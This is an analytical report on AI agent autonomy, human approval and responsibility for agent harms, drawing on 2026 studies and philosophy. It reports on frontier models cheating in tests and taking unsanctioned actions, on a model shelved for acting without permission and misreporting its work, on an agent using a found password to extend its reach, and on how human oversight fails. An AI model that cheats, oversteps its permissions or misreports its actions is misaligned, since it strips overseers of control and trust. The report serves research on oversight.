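These results are from December 2026. Small differences between models mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the overall range is far too wide to be due to chance, and it appears even among models from the same company. A business that swaps one Google model for another, with the same level of autonomy and the same permissions, could change its risk severalfold.

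The scenarios were built to give agents a chance to cheat, so the rates on everyday work could be quite different. Even the best score would matter at scale. If an agent faced 100 such tasks and cheated on each with an independent probability of 0.8%, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. An L1 user might take weeks to get through 100 tasks, while a company running L5 agents could finish them in a morning.

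The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" to describe models' behaviour, without necessarily implying that they intended to deceive. It warns that such behaviour can mislead users when success is hard to verify. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's study of security tests tried to get around the rules. The models' actions sometimes also affected people outside the tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities.

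In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, partly because the model acted without permission. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that it was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor at asking permission before it acted and at being honest about what it had done. It sometimes used outside tools without asking when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

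The two faults are worse together because someone who gives an agent a high level of autonomy has to rely on its report of what it did, and a false report can hide an overstep until it is too late to undo. This agent became better at working alone but less trustworthy when it did, which is evidence against the hope that agents will automatically become safer to leave alone as they become more capable. The trend can reverse, however. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than two months after the cancellation, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan and OpenAI used different tests, so the low rate doesn't prove that OpenAI has fixed the faults it found in September.

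### Whether more autonomy always means more risk

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as people hand over more control to an agent. If nothing else changes, the formula at the start of this section mostly supports this claim, because removing a person lets more errors through unless that person makes more errors than they catch.

Driving is the best-measured case of a machine doing better than people with nobody at the controls. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared human drivers with the US company Waymo's taxis over the 56.7 million driverless miles the taxis had covered by the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports to the federal road safety regulator and matched the human figures to the same cities and types of road. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury.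 They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo employees wrote the study, although the crash reports are public. The cars also hadn't driven far enough to compare death rates. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over the distance Waymo covered. But the difference in injuries is large enough to refute the claim that risk always rises with autonomy. A passenger in one of these taxis, who can set a destination and ask the car to pull over, is close to an L5 observer and is safer than with an average human driver.

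It is less clear what this means for the rest of the scale. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with the human drivers they replace, some of whom drive drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when people stop checking the same machine. Testing that would require comparing Waymo's cars with and without a trained person ready to take over. In OpenAI's experience with office agents, by contrast, many successful long tasks might have failed without human intervention.

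Driving also differs from open-ended office work in ways that make autonomy easier to justify. A driverless car does one kind of task, in areas its company has mapped and approved, and does it often enough for rare failures to show up. It can do terrible damage, but it can't extend its reach by finding a password and using it to control other machines. The PocketOS agent gained new powers halfway through a routine job, which nobody would have predicted from its previous staging work.

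Success is also easier to recognise on the road. A crash is usually obvious within seconds, and decades of records show how often human drivers crash. An office agent's mistake may go unnoticed in a contract for years, and few companies know how often their own employees make the same mistake. Traffic law applies to every driver, while what an office agent is allowed to do depends on what a particular user wants, which the user may never have written down. A car in difficulty can also usually pull over, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun.

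Some office tasks resemble driving more than others. An agent that only restarts crashed servers has a narrow job and fixed reach, and its owner can count how often a restart makes matters worse. After several thousand restarts, the owner would have a reasonable basis for letting it run without review. An agent that handles a traveller's whole inbox could run for just as long without producing the same kind of evidence, because next week's email may require something it has never done.

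## Why human approval weakens as agents do more

An approval step makes an agent safer only if the person approving catches its mistakes. In the formula from the previous section, the approver should lower *u*, the probability that nobody corrects an error in time. Someone who approves everything slows the agent down without lowering *u*.

Suppose the traveller's L4 agent asks to pay €640 for a non-refundable hotel room in Lisbon. To catch a bad booking, the traveller has to know the task, including where the client's office now is. They have to have followed the agent's plan, or they won't realise that it took the address from an old email. They have to foresee what saying yes will do, such as losing the money if the meeting moves. They also have to be alert, even if the last thirty requests were fine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a similar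 list. They point out that governance frameworks tell overseers what to do but say little about whether anyone can do it at every decision. (Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents.)

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which machines handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong.

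Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That includes emergencies, which need more skill than routine work, but operators lose skill when they rarely practise. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. People who ran a plant by hand, Bainbridge noted, would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

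Asking the operator to watch constantly doesn't help. Experiments had already found that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect those events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge was also sceptical of making operators keep a log, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

A company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The operator can't follow the controller's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable.

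This last point applies to some agents more than others. The traveller is able to choose a hotel and delegated the job to save time. They could check the agent's choice properly, but that would take much of the time they had hoped to save. The point about vigilance applies more widely. An L4 user is busier than Bainbridge's operators because requests keep arriving, but the user is still watching for dangerous requests, which are rare.

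### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

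These figures exaggerate the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions probably raised the 80% above what the radiologists would have managed alone. AI support can also make people better at a narrow task. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. On open-ended cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it, even though the model alone scored 92%. People can therefore fail to benefit from good advice as well as follow bad advice. An agent's approval requests can concern almost anything, so they are more like the open-ended cases than the mammograms.

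### Losing track of the work

People who delegate a task know less about it than people who do it themselves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and when they reviewed its work afterwards, many assumed that it had followed its plan. One compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting, and another spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. Whenever an agent fixed one problem, the developers had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

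In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reviews fail. They had 36 people use a coding agent on short Python tasks in a laboratory. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants still missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

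A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't necessarily help them judge its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they became more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. In the group's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

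Oversight can still work when people can recognize a problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. It reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between reading the agent's plan and watching its actions on screen, and they often missed actions while doing so.

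### Too many requests, too little information

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many actions in a row. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or haste, and a company that interprets it as growing trust could give an agent more freedom than its users want.

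Many requests also leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

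Better approval prompts do help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data.

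| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

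Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising it may not have helped, since the margin of error includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the shortest prompt, so 100 requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. A company that improves its prompts without reducing their number may therefore make approval fatigue worse.

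### Anthropic's test of human and automatic review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares human approval with automatic review, in which a second model checks each action. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The two figures also measure different things, since someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But the contrast suggests that people push back more when they can see an agent's overall plan.

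Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of this table is calculated from Anthropic's count of the cases where the testers and the reviewer disagreed.

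| | Automatic reviewer blocked the command | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic reviewer stopped alone. People were a poor backup in this test because they caught just 5% of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, which is worse than their overall rate.

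The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

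The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no stake in the code. A developer who might lose a real database would presumably look more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions.

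The volunteers in Hossain's study had no stake either, but they refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The studies differed in other ways too, but the gap is what we would expect from Bainbridge's point about rare events. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's conditions because most requests are harmless.

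Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

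These sessions were not a random sample, so the percentages can't show how common harm is under each system. If, for example, Anthropic's systems flagged one in 1,000 manually approved sessions and three in 1,000 automatically reviewed ones, serious harm would be slightly more common with automatic review, at 7.2 sessions per 100,000 compared with 6.3. Users also choose how to run the agent, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. So the experiment is better evidence than the flagged sessions, even though its setting was artificial.

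### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic concluded that automatic review is safer than the way people typically handle prompts, and made it the default from 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. For those users, the change moves routine work from L4 towards L5. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer automatic review, since it reports that business customers who use the feature complete about 25% more code changes.

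The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agreed that automatic review is better than constant confirmation prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he noted that automatic review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence that it can resist hostile instructions. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That would limit the damage whether the human or the automatic reviewer failed, as a narrower access token would have done at PocketOS.

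Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though human reviewers in its experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation makes more sense if these reviews are rare and deliberate, and the reviewer knows the system and has something to lose. Anthropic's experiment did not test reviews under those conditions. Bainbridge's argument applies to them too, because someone who has let the agent run all morning may know little about the state of the system when the one important request arrives, and would need time to catch up before approving it.

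### Redesigning agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue instead that using agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them, and that developers should take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capability.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans because these are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce agents whose mistakes are harder to spot, which would weaken oversight further. Each link is plausible, but they present the loop as a risk and offer no experiment that demonstrates all of it.

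One proposal is for developers to make users put in some effort at important moments. An agent might ask users to write down their own view before seeing its recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval rests on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. However, participants found it more helpful to imagine what would happen if a step changed. A company that chose between the two exercises by user satisfaction would therefore pick the less effective one. It's also unclear whether either exercise would still work after someone had seen it dozens of times.

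Developers could also ask for approval less often and about larger units of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent can act freely, grouping related changes for review, and automating checks that need no judgement. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight was based on a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Reviewing a plan therefore seems to prevent mistakes better than it prepares people to catch them, yet the developers who assumed that agents had followed their plans were relying on it to catch mistakes.

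A third group of proposals involves monitoring the reviewer. Software could flag reviews that get faster as the work gets more complex, or plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Dissanayake's results give some support to tracking review speed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. Their confidence and heart rate were of little use as warning signs.

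Planting errors would make bad requests more common, which might keep reviewers alert. But if attention fades as quickly as it seemed to in Dissanayake's laboratory, a company would have to plant a great many. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a system's failure rate would make the operator lose trust in it. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

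The remaining proposals for deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, include training, enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Dissanayake's study offers some support for maintaining people's knowledge of the task. Advanced programmers caught 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Feedback may also help, since participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out, but practice could also explain the improvement. Breaks alone look less promising because, if Anthropic's figures are typical, even a completely fresh reviewer would stop only about 17% of rare dangerous commands.

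Mitchell and colleagues also want deployers to choose overseers who know the work, don't benefit from approving it, and aren't under pressure to produce more. Most L4 agents fail the second condition by design, because the overseer is the user who wants the task done. For example, a traveller who checks a hotel booking also wants the trip arranged quickly.

They disagree that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also disagree that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or increase unjustified trust, and no display can fix a workplace that rewards fast approval. Grunde-McLaughlin's results support this argument about explanations.

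The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated AI that is aligned well enough to go without oversight, that the law requires oversight now, and that training on the approval of tired people could make agents less trustworthy.

Anthropic's experiment raises a somewhat different objection from these, that a second model may be better than a person at spotting dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues welcome automatic checks as a supplement, but only for matters that need no judgement. The experiment suggests that automatic checks can do more than that. Still, a model that recognises a destructive command can't tell whether the traveller would rather arrive late than leave at dawn. There is a much stronger case for asking people to make decisions that depend on what they want than for asking them to spot one dangerous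 command among a hundred safe ones.

### Approval and blame

Suppose the traveller approves the €640 payment and the hotel turns out to be across the river from the client. The log will record the approval, but it may not record that the request omitted the source of the address, or that it was the fortieth request that day. The traveller's employer could easily conclude that the traveller should have checked.

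An approval step can therefore fail as a safeguard and still shift blame onto the approver. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly argue that displays that only list and summarise an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability".

Whether the blame is fair depends partly on whether a reasonably careful person in the same position could have caught the mistake. If 86% of people approve a planted dangerous command, it is hard to treat any one of them as unusually negligent. But someone can still fairly be blamed if they made a real choice, for example by approving a command after reading a clear warning that it would delete the live database and having time to think.

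The company that designs the approval step decides how many requests people get, what each one shows and how long they have to answer. It also benefits from a record of their consent, so it may have a reason to keep an approval step that protects nobody else. For a primer listed by the Social Science Research Council, Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory and concluded that overseers need to understand the agent, see what it does, be able to control it, and step in before a small error grows. They also concluded that individual users should not carry this burden alone. A company that relies on its users' approval could at least plant harmless errors to find out whether users can catch real ones. If users miss most of the planted errors, the company has little basis for treating their approval as informed.

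## Responsibility: who can be blamed when an agent causes harm

Suppose the traveller's agent pays €640 for a hotel room on the wrong side of the river. Someone has to bear the cost, someone owes the client an explanation for the traveller's late arrival, and someone may deserve blame. These can be three different parties. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and an employer can be liable without having done anything wrong. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and face the consequences, and the traveller might owe this to the client even for a mistake nobody could have caught. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise.

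Blame is harder to assign than financial liability or the duty to explain, because a person has to deserve it. A legislature can decide who pays for the harm, and a company can appoint someone to explain it, but neither decision makes that person blameworthy.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have recognised two main excuses for causing harm: the person couldn't help it, or didn't know. A person therefore deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts, or should have known them. (A driver who never checks the brakes can't plead ignorance when they fail.)

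For ordinary products, someone usually meets these conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle. If it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect it. For a complicated machine, a manual describes how the machine will behave, which gives the operator the knowledge needed to control it.

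No manual can describe everything an agent will do. Control and knowledge are also divided among the user who makes the request, the deployer who puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, and the developer who trains the model or builds the agent. One person can have two of these roles. For example, a self-employed traveller who sets up their own agent is both user and deployer. In the table, the deployer is the traveller's employer.

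| Level | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (operator) | Control: high, chooses every step. Knowledge: high, sees every result | Control: sets the agent's tools and data. Knowledge: knows the job, but not each command | Control: shapes how the model usually behaves. Knowledge: knows common failures, but nothing about this trip |
| L3 (consultant) | Control: medium, can pause or redirect the work. Knowledge: medium, depends on the agent's questions and notes | Control: as at L1. Knowledge: knows little about individual runs | Control: also shapes when the agent asks for help. Knowledge: as at L1 |
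| L4 (approver) | Control: low, can refuse listed actions. Knowledge: low, mostly what the requests show | Control: can also require approval for certain actions. Knowledge: can find out how often approvers miss errors | Control: also shapes what a request shows. Knowledge: as at L1 |
| L5 (observer) | Control: very low, can start the agent or shut it off. Knowledge: very low until they read the log | Control: chose to let the agent run unreviewed. Knowledge: can estimate how often it fails, but not when | Control: shapes the agent's behaviour and built-in limits. Knowledge: as at L1 |

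The user meets both conditions less and less as the agent's autonomy rises. The deployer and developer still control how the agent generally behaves, but at L5 no person picks the hotel. The debate about responsibility gaps is largely about whether someone can deserve blame for a particular harm when they chose only the arrangement that made it possible.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Matthias argued that machines that learn would create such gaps:

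1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour as it operates, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So we can't justly hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
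5. Nobody else had more control, so for some harms nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, an executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting because of a lift system that learns traffic patterns. The manufacturer can reply that the system had adjusted itself to the building since it was installed. Matthias thought society would accept such machines anyway, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.

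The second premise doesn't quite fit today's agents, because developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release. But the third can still hold without the second, because an agent's behaviour depends on the emails and web pages it happens to read, and nobody can inspect a neural network and predict what it will do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reached a similar conclusion by ruling out each candidate for blame. In the example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the military that this could happen, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is not to blame if the machine really chose its own target. The machine can't be to blame either, because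 blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

This argument depends on the aircraft choosing its target in a strong sense. Sparrow allowed that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be similar enough to long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. The officer who orders the firing is still responsible. Most mistakes by office agents look more like stray shells. For example, picking the wrong hotel because it used an old address doesn't suggest that an agent has goals of its own.

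Human approval doesn't fully remove the problem of assigning blame. Sparrow noted that a fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer to tell friend from enemy. A traveller who approves a payment to an address the agent supplied is in a similar position.

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that this debate has concentrated only on the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. The paper distinguishes three other kinds of gap.

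In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to explain it to the patient. A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain a decision to citizens. As public agencies automate, discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private companies. Some US states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the software's mistakes.

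The active responsibility gap arises when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil that duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are someone else's concern.

These gaps need different remedies. A detailed activity log could help the traveller's employer explain a bad booking, but it wouldn't give anyone more control over the booking when it was made. Compensation helps the victim without showing who was at fault. Training the manager might prevent the harm, so it could be more useful than a perfect method of assigning blame.

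### Many hands and the nearest human

Sometimes many people are each slightly at fault, but none of them is at fault enough to match the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Several programmers and executives had contributed to its development, so it was hard to identify the people most responsible.

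Agents can lengthen the chain by delegating to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that each agent in a chain may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through all of them unquestioned. The traveller's agent could give the old address to a hotel-booking agent, which could give it to a taxi-booking agent, even though each followed its instructions correctly.

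Blame can also fall mainly on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they estimated it from a tank that stayed full, but newspapers blamed human error.

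The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, faced an even more confusing machine. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed over control. The aircraft then stalled at such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if the correction had caused the stall. The pilots made serious mistakes. But under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so only the humans could have failed.

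In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charging the driver, whom prosecutors later charged. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that the driver could have braked, but argue that some responsibility also belongs to Uber, which chose to test unsafe technology on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

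Elish points out that the Therac-25 did not produce a moral crumple zone. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. A person is therefore most likely to be blamed unfairly when they appear to have had a chance to intervene.

For AI agents, this suggests that the risk of unfairly blaming the user is greatest at L3 and L4. It is lower at L1, where the user controls each step, and at L5, where the user plainly doesn't. An L4 user has little control but leaves a record of approvals, which looks like control to anyone who doesn't know how little control approvals give. Moving an agent from L4 to L5 could therefore end the unfair blame but leave no one to blame, unless the deployer accepts responsibility for the change.

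### Whether the gap is real

Several philosophers argue that there is no responsibility gap, because people can answer for the decision to delegate. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. On this view, being in command can make someone responsible even if they did not choose the target. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that responsibility for such weapons is distributed along the military chain of command.

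This reply works well for a deployer that has tested its agent. If a company runs an L5 agent on 10,000 bookings a year and knows that one in 5,000 contains a serious error, it should expect about two serious errors a year, even though it can't know which customers they will affect. Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors, but blame for taking a risk doesn't require precise foresight. For example, someone who fires a gun into a crowd can be blamed without knowing who will be hit.

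Matthias also conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequately warning of their dangers. This allows much of the blame his main argument seemed to rule out.

The reply is weaker for people who had little choice about delegating, such as a traveller whose employer requires them to use an L4 agent. It fails when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. And a deployer that knowingly accepted a small risk may deserve only mild blame, however terrible the result.

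Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017), in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, include this mismatch in their definition of a gap, which exists if a harm calls for a certain degree of accountability and nobody can fittingly bear that much. They argue that everyday moral concepts can deal with new technology. We can blame someone for being careless, but if everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident and it would be a mistake to look for a culprit.

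Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that machines will cause some harms for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this is new or necessarily wrong. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society can accept such harms if the technology reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

Both replies require a standard of reasonable care, and engineers have had much longer to develop one for bridges than for agents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume the point in dispute, since nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. They also worry that engineers would set the standard and judge their own conduct by it. Courts used to rely on doctors' opinions this way in malpractice cases, but have moved away from it because professional opinion can protect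 the profession.

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is more flexible than the gap argument assumes. Besides blaming a culprit, people can respond to a harm by demanding an explanation, expressing disapproval or insisting on changes, and they can direct these responses at the technology itself. This successfully counters the claim that responsibility disappears altogether, but the other responses are less convincing as a substitute for blame. Someone whose records an agent has deleted may want to know who wronged them, and correcting the agent doesn't answer that question.

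Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. The person who chooses may suffer lasting guilt even if they chose well, and letting a machine choose could spare them that guilt.

However, few of the harms in this debate result from tragic choices. Someone could have prevented the wrong hotel booking without sacrificing anything important. Companies would also have a reason to describe ordinary carelessness as tragedy. Danaher had already warned in 2016 that when people want retribution and can't find a fitting target, they may look for a scapegoat.

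The replies show that people can sometimes be blamed for what an autonomous agent does, because someone chose its level of autonomy, its permissions and how much to test it. Blame is harder to assign when each of these choices was reasonable or only slightly careless but the damage was severe.

### Meaningful human control

Designers can also try to prevent such cases. "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate about autonomous weapons, and many governments endorsed it before anyone had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

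According to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may not meet the first condition, because they may see good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to whole systems of people and machines.

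A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, one program failed this test because it had learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were right until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, an agent that takes clients' addresses from old emails books the right hotels only while those addresses are current.

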